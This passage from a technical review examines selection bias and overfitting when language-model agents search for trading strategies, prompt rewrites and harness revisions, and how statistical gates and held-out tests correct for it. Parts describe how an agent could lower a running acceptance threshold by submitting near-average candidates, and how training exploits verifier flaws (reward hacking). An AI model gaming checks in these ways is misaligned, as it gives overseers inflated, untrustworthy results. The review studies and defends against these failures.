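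### A strategy that could see the future

Gencay planted a strategy that had access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the search years and 51.5 on the held-out years. It had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00 and also passed the PBO check.

Correcting for the number of trials can't detect leaked data, and the held-out test couldn't detect it here either, because the held-out data contained the same leak. Only the rule that kept the next day's returns out of the agent's tools protected the searches from the leak.

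An analyst would notice a Sharpe ratio of 35 without any statistics. Gencay calls the example deliberately extreme, and a subtler leak could produce a plausible ratio of 1.5. Zhang reports a realistic case in *Hard to Fool*, where one of 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi passed the tests but turned out to use trading volume from the same hour it was predicting. This leak occurred even though *Hard to Fool* also restricted what a proposal could contain, so a fixed menu prevents leaks only if its designer has checked every item on it.

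### What passed

Gencay also ran the checks on passive investments, to test whether they would reject everything. On the nine held-out years of ETF data, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). Gencay calls both "certified" because their intervals exclude zero.

The second result may depend on how Gencay defines the Sharpe ratio. The later study uses the mean return without subtracting the risk-free rate, and the August study appears to do the same, judging by its returns. US Treasury bills paid a little over 2% a year on average in this period. Subtracting that would lower the mixed portfolio's ratio by almost 0.2 and probably bring zero inside its interval, but the index fund would still pass.

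The passive investments also show why the trial count has to match how someone chose the strategy. Deflating a portfolio of equal holdings in the shares for the agent's 102 trials gives a ratio of 0.45. But nobody picked this portfolio from those trials, so the right count is one, which gives a ratio of 0.99.

Other results also show that a held-out profit proves little on its own. A portfolio with random weights made 23% on the ETFs over the nine years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.55. Trend following, which has decades of research behind it, made 55% with a ratio of 0.49, but its interval included zero.

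Gencay also tested a personal system for trading gold. It made 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold returned 257%. Gencay counted it as one trial because its rules were fixed in advance. That count is right only if no one tuned the rules on the earlier gold prices.

### MadEvolve's case against luck

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion about strategies found by language models. The system starts with a working program for trading bitcoin and has several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, repeatedly rewrite parts of it. It keeps a varied collection of versions, favoring those that earn the most in simulated trading on 2024 data, and builds new versions from them. Kvasiuk and colleagues then ran the most profitable version on data from January to October 2025, which the search had not used.

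The original program had a Sharpe ratio of 4.81 in 2024 and 3.82 in 2025. The table shows how much the winning version of each run improved on it.

| Part of the program rewritten | Versions scored | Gain in Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Gain in Sharpe ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much bitcoin to hold | 990 | +0.02 | +0.62 |
| How to place orders | 997 | +1.69 | +1.29 |
| Both | 1,059 | +1.70 | +1.29 |
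| Both, plus the price forecast | 743 | +4.04 | +1.83 |

In the last run, simulated profit for 2024 rose from $83,000 to $1.85 million. To test whether this could be luck, Kvasiuk and colleagues imagined a search in which every program is as good as the original and profits vary randomly around $83,000. They estimated the standard deviation as the original's profit divided by its Sharpe ratio, or about $17,000. The best of 335 such programs should then earn about $141,000 by the √(2 ln N) rule. The actual profit was 103 standard deviations above the original's, and they call this result overwhelmingly inconsistent with luck.

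The count of 335 should be 743, the number of programs the run scored over its 334 generations. This correction raises the luck threshold by only about $4,000.

The standard deviation matters far more. The winning program traded almost 15 times as much as the original, and larger trades increase both the profit and its random variation. Dividing the winner's profit by its Sharpe ratio gives a standard deviation of about $210,000, 12 times the figure used in the test.

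The Sharpe ratio avoids this problem because trade size largely cancels out of it. Its standard error over one year is about 1, so the gain of 4.04 is about four standard errors, not 103. If all 743 programs were really as good as the original and their errors were independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 8.0 on average, compared with the winner's 8.85. Judging by the 2024 data alone, luck could explain most of the gain.

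Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that treating the programs as independent overstates the role of luck, since each program builds on earlier ones. That is true when the programs are similar, but a search guided by its own scores can also overfit far more than independent draws would, as in Dwork and colleagues' experiment with random labels.

The 2025 data are better evidence. All four winners improved on the original in that test, and the largest gain in Sharpe ratio was 1.83, a little under half the same program's gain in 2024. With only 283 days of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. If that program's daily results had a correlation of 0.5 with the original's, the gain of 1.83 would be about 1.6 standard errors. The four comparisons also share one baseline and one test period, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

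Kvasiuk and colleagues also point out that held-out profit kept rising as the search went on, which wouldn't happen if the search were only fitting noise. This argument has the same weakness as the first, because the original program was already profitable and making its trades larger would raise profits in both years. They allowed for this in a separate analysis. Under their model of trading costs, making the original program's trades 15 times larger would have earned about $380,000 in the 2025 test. The evolved program earned $724,000, so a substantial part of its profit came from something other than trade size.

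Kvasiuk and colleagues limited the number of adjustable settings after pilot runs without a limit failed out of sample. If those pilots used the 2025 data, that data influenced the design of the search and was not a fully independent test. The simulator may also overstate profits, because it combines prices from several exchanges and assumes that every order fills once the price passes its limit. Any profit that depends on these simplifications would appear in both years. Few real funds approach even the original program's Sharpe ratio of 3.82. Kvasiuk and colleagues say that their results don't transfer directly to live trading.

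### The campaigns in *Hard to Fool*

Zhang's system divides the data into a discovery period, a validation period and a final holdout on which each strategy can be tested only once. At each stage, a strategy has to pass every test on a list, such as making a profit after costs and still doing so if costs are higher. *Hard to Fool* covers about two dozen campaigns on options, shares, funds and prediction markets, and most of the hypotheses failed.

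The best-documented strategy found by a language model came from the thirteenth run of one campaign. On Mondays and Tuesdays, it sold options on a fund that tracks large technology shares whenever the premium exceeded 10% of the largest possible payout.

| Stage | Trades | Average profit, as a share of the largest payout | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 221 | 5.69% | 2.94 |
| Validation | 43 | 4.82% | 3.34 |
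| Final holdout | 72 | 0.52% | 0.26 |

Zhang rejected the strategy because it failed one of the nine holdout tests. A system that accepted any strategy with a high validation score would have adopted this one.

The validation score didn't fully account for the search, because Zhang's design corrects the validation test only for a shortlist of at most three strategies. If the twelve earlier runs had used the same validation months, their candidates would count as trials too. The holdout needed no such correction, but it lasted only six months. If the Sharpe ratios are annual, the standard error of the holdout ratio is about 1.4, so the result is much stronger evidence against a true ratio above 3 than against a ratio of 1.

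In another campaign, four of 232 simple trading rules passed the discovery stage. All four used the same feature, and between them they recommended buying after both a 20-day rise and a 20-day fall. Since opposite conditions worked equally well, the rules had profited from a generally rising market. Correcting for 232 trials doesn't address this, because the correction tests whether a rule beats zero, and holding the funds would also have done that. Zhang took three of the rules to validation, and all three failed.

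Two findings survived, though Zhang doesn't attribute either to a language model. First, shares with a high proportion of trading away from public exchanges tend to have lower returns afterwards. The t-ratios for this finding ran from −3.1 to −5.8, and the largest in magnitude would remain significant after a correction for thousands of tests. Second, shares that fall most on days of a market-wide crash tend to recover. Zhang had registered the opposite hypothesis, that large moves would continue, and found the recovery after that hypothesis failed. The second finding should therefore be corrected for the alternatives that Zhang could have noticed.

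### Weighing the studies together

In all three studies, the best score from a search was much higher than the later result. Sharpe ratios of 1.69 and 2.94 fell to 0.18 and 0.26, and MadEvolve's largest gain fell by more than half. The studies provide much less evidence about whether language models can find good strategies, because their held-out tests were too short. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, about what Gencay's passive investments achieved, would have only a 22% chance of passing a four-year test. The chance would be 44% for a nine-year test, and a test would need to last about 22 years for the chance to reach 80%. Gencay's conclusion that every discovered strategy failed would therefore be expected even if some were fairly good.

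Testing the checks on strategies known to be good would show how often the checks reject strategies with a real advantage. Gencay planted a strategy that cheats but none with a modest, real advantage, and the later study has the same gap. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) describes a more informative design, which tests investment signals proposed by language models in a synthetic market. The experimenters know which signals are real, so they can count how many real signals and how many false ones pass.

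The studies are also few and closely connected. Gencay built and evaluated a system alone, and the later study reuses it. Zhang built the system in *Hard to Fool* and wrote the audit in which only 9% of trading papers reported an adjusted result, so there is little independent work to compare with either researcher's. The models are no longer the most capable. GPT-4.1 produced most of Gencay's results, and Zhang's standard setup uses a model with only seven billion parameters. A better model might propose strategies with higher true Sharpe ratios, and more of them might pass. Its results would still need correction, and it could increase the number of trials by making large searches cheaper to run.

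Gencay suggests the same approach for other kinds of agent but did not test it outside finance. For a programming agent, this would mean recording every patch that the agent scores on the visible tests, then evaluating the chosen patch on hidden ones. Held-out tests should be easier to arrange for programming than for finance, where researchers would have to wait four years for another four years of market data.

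## Corrections used inside a running search

The corrections described so far adjust the winner's score after the search ends. An agent can also apply a correction while it searches, accepting a candidate only if its score clears a threshold and stopping when nothing seems likely to pass. This could keep the agent from building on a lucky result for many rounds, and could save most of the compute a hopeless search would use. But a correction that is sound for a finished search can fail in a running one, because the agent's own candidates affect the threshold and each acceptance changes what the agent proposes next.

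### How mediocre candidates lower the threshold

Gençay moved the deflation threshold inside the trading search described earlier. After each backtest, the system recalculates

B = √V · K(N),

where N is the number of trials so far and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. A candidate becomes the new best if it beats the previous best and exceeds B. Because B keeps changing, the system checks the winner again at the end, using the complete ledger. If the winner fails, the search reports "no certifiable discovery".

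An extra trial gives luck another chance, so it should raise the threshold. A mediocre trial lowers it. Suppose the next candidate scores exactly the average of the N earlier ones. The sum of squared deviations from the average stays the same, but the variance formula now divides it by N instead of N − 1. The standard deviation √V therefore shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The count factor K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so it rises by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). Together,

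relative change in B ≈ −(1/(2N)) · (1 − 1/ln N),

which is negative from the third trial on. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

For a candidate d standard deviations from the average, the same calculation gives a change of (1/(2N)) · (d² − 1 + 1/ln N). After 30 trials, any candidate within about 0.8 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold. If scores are roughly normal, more than half of candidates fall in that range. This does little harm in an ordinary search, because the occasional extreme score raises the variance again. But the threshold falls when an agent proposes an unusual number of candidates with near-average scores, such as slight variations on an average strategy.

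Suppose 30 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.83. If the agent adds 30 more candidates whose Sharpe ratios all equal the average of the first 30, the threshold falls to 0.66, although the search is now twice as long. A strategy with a ratio of 0.75 would fail before these additions and pass after them.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, which stops V from falling below a fixed value (here 0.120, taken from the trial scores of eight earlier searches). In the example, the floor would keep the threshold at 0.81. The second is a threshold that can rise but never fall, which would stay at 0.83. However, a few widely scattered scores early in the search can leave this threshold too high until the end. This rule also gives an agent that already has a passing winner a reason to propose more middling candidates, since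 unusual ones might raise the threshold and make the winner fail the final check.

The system counts every trial in full, even though many are near-copies. Using an effective number of trials instead would make the problem worse, because near-copies would lower both that number and the variance.

For success rates, the noise-only threshold described earlier, p₀ + K(N)σ, avoids the problem because it rises with every trial and an agent can't lower it by proposing mediocre plans.

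To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average candidates after the 30th trial. The unprotected threshold fell in every replay, by a median of 0.18. With the variance floor, the median fall was 0.05, and the threshold that can't fall did not change. After the insertion, a candidate passed in four of the 12 searches with the unprotected threshold and in one with either defence.

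There is little evidence that a language model would exploit the flaw without prompting. When GPT-4.1 saw a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% when it saw a threshold that couldn't fall. These are medians of three searches each, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

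### Searches that mostly reported nothing

Gençay wrote down the settings, comparisons and decision rules before running any search, and automated tests checked that the searches used those settings. Each of the 53 searches had up to a hundred candidates. Sixteen searches had no threshold and reported a strategy every time. Of the 37 with a threshold, 36 reported no discovery.

The table compares matching searches with and without the threshold. The other 21 searches with a threshold tested different stopping rules and kinds of feedback, and none reported a discovery. Where a search reported no discovery, the held-out figure is for the strategy it would otherwise have chosen.

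| Model and data | Threshold | Searches | Reported a strategy | Median held-out Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shares | No | 5 | 5 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, shares | Yes | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shares | No | 5 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shares | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | No | 3 | 3 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, company accounts | No | 3 | 3 | 0.77 |
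| GPT-4.1, company accounts | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |

The threshold changed what the searches reported, but there is no sign that it helped them find better strategies. The one strategy that passed had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Gençay takes this pass as a sign that the threshold can discriminate. The pass shows that a strategy can clear the threshold, but some strategies from searches without a threshold did equally well on the held-out data.

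The 95% interval for every strategy included zero. As in the earlier searches, the intervals extended about 0.9 on each side, which was too wide to rule out a moderately good strategy. Gençay again planted no strategy with a real advantage, so the study can't show how many good strategies the threshold rejects.

A rough calculation suggests it would reject most of them. After a hundred trials, the variance floor alone keeps the threshold at about 0.88 or higher. With five years of data, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would exceed 0.88 only about 27% of the time. The threshold is stricter than it needs to be partly because each hundred trials contained only 6 to 8 effectively independent return streams. The searches that used company accounts may have missed discoveries, although a rising market could also explain their held-out results.

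Gençay also tested two stopping rules. One ends the search when the threshold has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. It stopped each search after 8 or 9 trials, at a cost of about $0.10 instead of $1.80. The other rule starts the search with 100 credits, deducts one per trial and adds 20 whenever a candidate passes. It saved nothing, because in each of its three searches one candidate passed, added the extra credits and then failed the final check.

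Stopping after eight trials loses nothing if no candidate is any good. But if one candidate in 50 had a real advantage, eight trials would include at least one such candidate only 15% of the time, compared with 87% for a hundred trials.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many self-improving agents use a simpler rule and keep any change that raises the score on the selection set. Hu and Tang studied this greedy rule in the instruction-rewriting loops described earlier. They fixed their main hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times, with four rewrites in each of 20 rounds. These runs produced the inflation reported earlier, which was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256.

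Their noise model splits the error in each comparison into two parts:

measured gain of rewrite k = true gain of rewrite k + c + ηₖ.

The four rewrites share the error c because the loop compares each of them with the same current instruction on the same items. Each rewrite also has its own separate error, ηₖ. The shared error can't change which rewrite comes first, so on fresh items only the separate errors inflate the winner's average score. The size of this inflation can be calculated with the earlier formula for unequal plans, using 1.03 as the expected maximum for four candidates.

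Accepting only positive gains adds a further selection effect. Suppose a single rewrite is worse than the current instruction by one standard error. Its measured gain is right on average, but the loop accepts it only if the measurement error exceeds one standard error in its favor. Among accepted cases, the error averages 1.53 standard errors, so the loop records an average gain of about half a standard error when it has made the instruction worse. This situation is common because most rewrites after the first round were harmful.

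The model worked well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 selection items, it predicted that their measured gains would be 9.0 points too high on average, and the observed figure was 9.1, though the predictions were off by several points on individual tasks. For changes accepted after an earlier success, it predicted 9.7 points, but the observed figure was 5.2.

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same items causes this difference, through an effect they call lock-in. As in Chen and Li's proof, an old winner's inflated score protects against false upgrades, but it may also block real improvements. If that score is 14 points too high, a new rewrite without the same luck has to be 14 points better to tie.

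Drawing new selection items every round would remove this effect, but it made the results worse in one exploratory comparison on sorting questions by type. The loop accepted twice as many changes, and its average held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison had only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

### Better single decisions, but no better runs

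Hu and Tang tested stricter rules that should avoid harmful changes. Their Bayes gate uses shrinkage to estimate each rewrite's true gain and accepts the best rewrite only if both the estimate and the measured gain are positive. If the rewrites' errors are independent, the measured gain has to exceed

−μ · e²/s²,

where μ is the average true gain of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of the true gains and e is the standard error of a measured gain. A pilot run supplied μ and s. On the question-sorting task, rewrites by the smallest model after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. With 16 items and a typical standard error of 8 points, a rewrite would need a measured gain of about 12 points, or two extra correct answers. With 256 items, less than one point would be enough.

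The gate improved isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average gate decision raised it by 0.28. But over whole runs, the gate finished 2.1 points behind the greedy rule, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead.

About two thirds of that shortfall came from the arithmetic task, where μ and s were estimated from a single pilot run. Those estimates were probably poor, because the gate accepted almost as many changes there as the greedy rule did, and more of them were harmful. Lock-in could also have contributed. The gate's threshold assumes fresh items, but when the set is reused, the current instruction's lucky score already acts as a threshold, and the gate adds another. The gate also ignores how an accepted change affects later proposals. The experiment didn't separate these causes.

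A second rule, select-then-confirm, chooses a rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind the greedy rule, a difference that could be chance. Each half has only eight of the 16 items, so the rule often chooses the wrong rewrite or fails to confirm a good one. The loop also uses the same two halves every round, so the confirming half is no longer fresh data after the first decision.

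Ordinary significance tests were much worse on the question-sorting task. With an exact McNemar test at the 5% level, the gain was about 7 points smaller than the greedy rule's for the smaller Qwen model and 12 points smaller for the larger one. Many early rewrites were real improvements, but 16 items were too few for them to reach significance.

A larger selection set helped on that task. With 256 items instead of 16, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4, although each decision required 16 times as many evaluations. The larger set had no clear benefit on arithmetic. It didn't detectably help GEPA, the prompt optimizer, either, because GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with a small set for the same number of evaluations.

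GEPA's reported gains were far more accurate with the larger set, though. With 16 items, the reported gain on question sorting was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On a banking-message task, the reported gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

A loop can correct its reported gain without changing which rewrites it accepts. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used on its rewrites with 16 selection items. The estimated gain was then right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

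### PACE's betting test

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test assumes the number of cases is fixed in advance, so checking it after every case makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The PACE test is "anytime-valid", meaning that the limit on its error rate holds however often the agent checks.

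The test works like a series of bets on the new prompt, starting with a stake of 1. The agent runs the current prompt and the new one on the same items and ignores items where both succeed or both fail. The stake rises by half when only the new prompt succeeds and falls by half when only the current one does. The agent accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20 and keeps the current one if the items run out first.

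If the new prompt is no better, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the average stake never exceeds 1, even if the agent stops betting once the stake reaches 20. If the stake reached 20 more than one time in 20, those cases alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever accepting such a prompt is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins in a row, and more if there are any losses. An exact McNemar test with a fixed sample needs only five wins out of five. In six exploratory runs with 16 selection items, a variant of PACE that adjusts the size of its bets accepted no changes. Under the same conditions, the greedy rule gained about 16 points on the question-sorting task.

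The 5% guarantee holds only if a new prompt that is no better has at most a one-half chance of winning each deciding item, whatever the earlier items showed. Choosing the best of four rewrites on the same items breaks this condition, because the choice favors rewrites that were lucky on those items. A Bonferroni correction could fix this by raising the required stake from 20 to 80, which would take at least 11 wins.

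Reusing the same items across rounds is harder to fix. Once earlier results on those items have influenced a new prompt, its outcomes on them are no longer like fresh coin tosses. If an agent writes a prompt to correct its failures on those items, the prompt can win most of the bets without being better on new items. Shawn proves the guarantee only for a single candidate and leaves the effect of reuse to experiments.

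In those experiments, small Qwen models revised their prompts using 40 selection items, and Shawn measured the true effect of each accepted change on 120 separate items. Shawn first gave the models a prompt containing a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a known, large improvement. PACE made that one change in every run. The greedy rule made three or more changes per run on average, and 30% to 42% of those changes did not improve performance on the separate items.

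When Shawn made the models' answers partly random and there was no large improvement to find, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE accepted fewer than one. The greedy rule lowered the weakest model's accuracy by about five points. Hu and Tang found no such decline in their preregistered runs.

The planted improvement raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so it was easy to detect. With a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 of a possible 18 points, while the greedy rule gained all 18. A test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE in the main experiment, so the benefit came mostly from requiring strong evidence. Stopping early saved about 18% of the evaluations.

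### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE limits the error rate for each candidate, so a run that tests 100 useless ones could accept up to five of them on average. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, divides one error budget among all the decisions in a run, which limits the chance of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement. Each change then needs more evidence to be accepted. Dividing a 5% budget equally among 100 candidates would raise PACE's required stake from 20 to 2,000, which takes at least 19 wins.

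*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a more lenient method called TRUST. It limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted, much as controlling the false discovery rate does for a shortlist. It also tolerates a small loss, so the evidence has to show only that a candidate isn't much worse than the current version. The test becomes easier as the agent accepts more updates. With a 10% budget spread evenly over 20 rounds, the first candidate would need a stake of 200, but after four acceptances the requirement would fall to 40. A language model can also give promising candidates a larger share of the budget.

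TRUST corrects for reused items by requiring a larger lead when an item is likely to have appeared in an earlier round. If the tolerated loss is 2 points, half of the items have appeared before, and the correction strength is 0.05, the new version's average lead must exceed 3 points before the evidence counts in its favor. The guarantee holds only if the chosen strength is at least as large as the true effect of reuse, which the method doesn't measure.

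In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems, 2.8% of the updates TRUST accepted were inferior, compared with 45.6% under the greedy rule. TRUST also had the highest average gain of the methods compared, 24.8 points. Hu and Tang, by contrast, found that their stricter rules brought no improvement over whole runs. Tolerating small losses may explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed, and the agents in the TRUST experiments could edit more than their instructions.

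Small tolerated losses can add up, however. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove that if an agent compares its score on each type of task only with the current version's score, its performance on one type can decline a little with every update while the average rises. In 13 of 30 runs with no check on individual types, the agent lost a type of task this way at some point. Comparing each type's score with its original or best score so far prevented this in all 30 runs.

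Hamm and Zhang also show how to reuse a selection set safely if the agent learns only whether each candidate was accepted. As with SparseValidate, the correction has to cover every possible sequence of results. With 100 decisions and at most five acceptances, there are at most about 10 billion sequences, so the set would have to be roughly eight times as large as for a single decision. Optimizers that learn from their failures would need separate items for feedback.

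### Measuring the winner again

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, reduced selection inflation by repeating measurements. In their benchmark, DeepPlanning, an agent plans trips lasting several days and a program checks each plan against requirements. A language model repeatedly revised the agent's harness (the instructions, tools and code around its model). Each round produced two candidate revisions. The search used 48 tasks to choose between them and held out another 72.

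Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, Tian and colleagues ran each candidate four times on all 48 tasks. They also prove that the √(2 ln N) rule remains an upper limit when candidates differ in quality. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among all N candidates, so the winner's score is too high by at most s√(2 ln N) on average, where s is the standard error of each score.

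Scores range from 0 to 1, and one run over the 48 tasks has a standard error of about 0.023. For searches with 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06 if each candidate is run once and half that if each is run four times. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 between two four-run averages as noise.

The researchers measured each accepted revision again with four new runs and used the new score as the standard for the next round. They introduced this step after one lucky score in an earlier search led the agent to reject eight revisions in a row, a pattern that resembles the lock-in effect. In the main search with Qwen3.5-4B, three accepted revisions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the agent chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

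These drops average 0.030, but picking the better of two equal candidates, with four runs each, should overstate its score by only about 0.007. The three revisions are selected examples, and scores on this benchmark also drifted by up to 0.05 from night to night. In the search with Qwen3.5-9B, the three accepted revisions had almost the same average score the second time.

New runs on the same 48 search tasks remove luck in the agent's answers, but checking whether a revision suits those tasks better than others requires held-out tasks. On the 72 held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 with the smaller model and from 0.32 to 0.44 with the larger one. The smaller model gained almost the same amount as on the search tasks, and the larger model gained about twice as much as it had on them, so the results show no sign of overfitting to the search tasks.

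The 0.035 margin doesn't account for the choice of the 72 tasks. If gains varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, that choice would add a standard error of about 0.035, still far smaller than either gain.

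## Errors that selection corrections do not remove

A correction for the number of trials, or a test on fresh cases, takes the luck out of a winner's score. Neither affects what the score measures. These methods assume that S = θ + ε, where ε averages zero and θ is the plan's success rate in real use. If test answers have leaked, the verifier rewards the wrong thing, or the real work differs from the test cases, the score contains a further error, b:

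S = θ + b + ε.

Running more cases reduces ε but leaves b unchanged.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Suppose the answers to 10 of the 50 test cases have leaked into the agent's tools, so every plan solves those ten. A plan with a true success rate of 60% will then score 68% on average. More data makes this false improvement look more certain. With 5,000 cases, a fifth of them leaked, the standard error is only 0.7 points, so the same plan would beat a 60% baseline measured without the leak by more than 11 standard errors, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for a trillion trials. Held-out cases from the same source contain the same leak, which is why the strategy that Gencay planted also passed its final test.

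A verifier can also make the same error on every plan. Arbuzov points out that a bias that raises every score by the same amount can't change which plan scores highest. The bias makes the forecast wrong, but the company may still choose the right plan, and a comparison with a baseline remains fair if the same verifier scored both on the same cases.

Adding judges does little to reduce a bias they share. In Arbuzov's model, where Kish's formula applies, 12 judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce the bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. The judges' random errors do average out, so the panel's verdicts become more consistent but stay almost as biased. Knowing the particular bias helps in choosing a correction. For example, showing a language model two answers in both orders cancels a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for longer answers.

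### A bias that grows with the search

A bias towards particular plans is more dangerous, because a large search is likely to find those plans. Suppose one plan in every thousand is worthless but gets a near-perfect score because of a flaw in the verifier. The chance that a search includes such a plan is 2% with 20 plans, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Scoring the plan again with the same verifier gives the same near-perfect score, even on new cases. A longer search can therefore make the chosen plan worse, whereas with ordinary sampling noise the winner is on average at least as good as a randomly chosen plan.

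This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms in 2018:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the true value plus noise, so the highest score is partly luck. Selection inflation is this form.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the true value among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, after which extra length adds nothing.
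- **Causal:** the measure and the true value have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** an agent actively manipulates the measure.

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. One large reward model served as the true standard, and they trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to each question, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up its true score. The true score first rose with n and then fell, following

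R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gain over a single answer, and α and β depend on the small model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is four times β, for example, the peak comes at about 150 answers, and the gain from a search over 10,000 is about a fifth lower than at the peak.

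If the only error were normally distributed noise, the shrinkage formula would hold and the true score would keep rising with the measured one. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in the true score mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, though they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how noise alone affects the correlation between a measure and the goal among the top scorers. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls very slowly towards zero. If very large errors are common enough, it becomes negative, because an extremely high score is then most likely due to an extremely large error. By the paper's rough rule for such errors, an overall correlation of 0.99 makes it unsafe to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates,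 and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A success rate over 50 cases has nearly normal sampling noise, so the danger comes mainly from rare, large mistakes by the verifier.

A learned verifier can also run out of information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the expected gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

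Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K measures the amount of search in the same units as d², M is the number of comparisons used to train the verifier, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the question. The limit set by M is a version of the √(2 ln N) rule. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no one can use the data to find an answer better than the best of those. For best-of-N, the formula implies that the number of candidates worth scoring grows roughly in proportion to M.

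Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model as the true standard. The highest true gain closely tracked √ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest verifier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) presents a method that stops after fewer samples and outperformed ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where further search was harmful.

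### Faulty verifiers in practice

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot for which a model proposed up to 75 short movements at each step and a predictor estimated how safe and useful each would be. They made the predictor faulty by adding random errors to the positions of objects, or by having it model the robot's arm as responding too weakly or too strongly. Averaging repeated predictions would cancel out new random errors, but not the error from a wrong model of the arm, which is the same every time.

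With an accurate predictor, choosing from 75 movements instead of one raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty predictors, these shares were 47.0% and 9.1%, so the search still helped slightly overall.

The harm is clearer in individual decisions. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the runs with random position errors and removed every movement that the predictor rated unsafe. The best remaining movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the same predictor could catch these movements. Part of the increase may come from decisions in which only the larger set contained any movement rated safe.

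Khattar and colleagues also highlight individual tasks in which the completion rate fell sharply with more search. On a task that involved handing over a soda, it fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Each figure comes from only ten episodes, and they chose the examples from 180 combinations of task and fault, so some of these declines may themselves be due to chance and selection.

Training a model against a verifier can exploit the verifier's flaws faster than drawing more candidates does. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training sampled only 320 answers, but on separate test questions the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model already gave many wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and training made those more common. A held-out evaluation with that verifier would therefore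 have shown a success rate above 99%.

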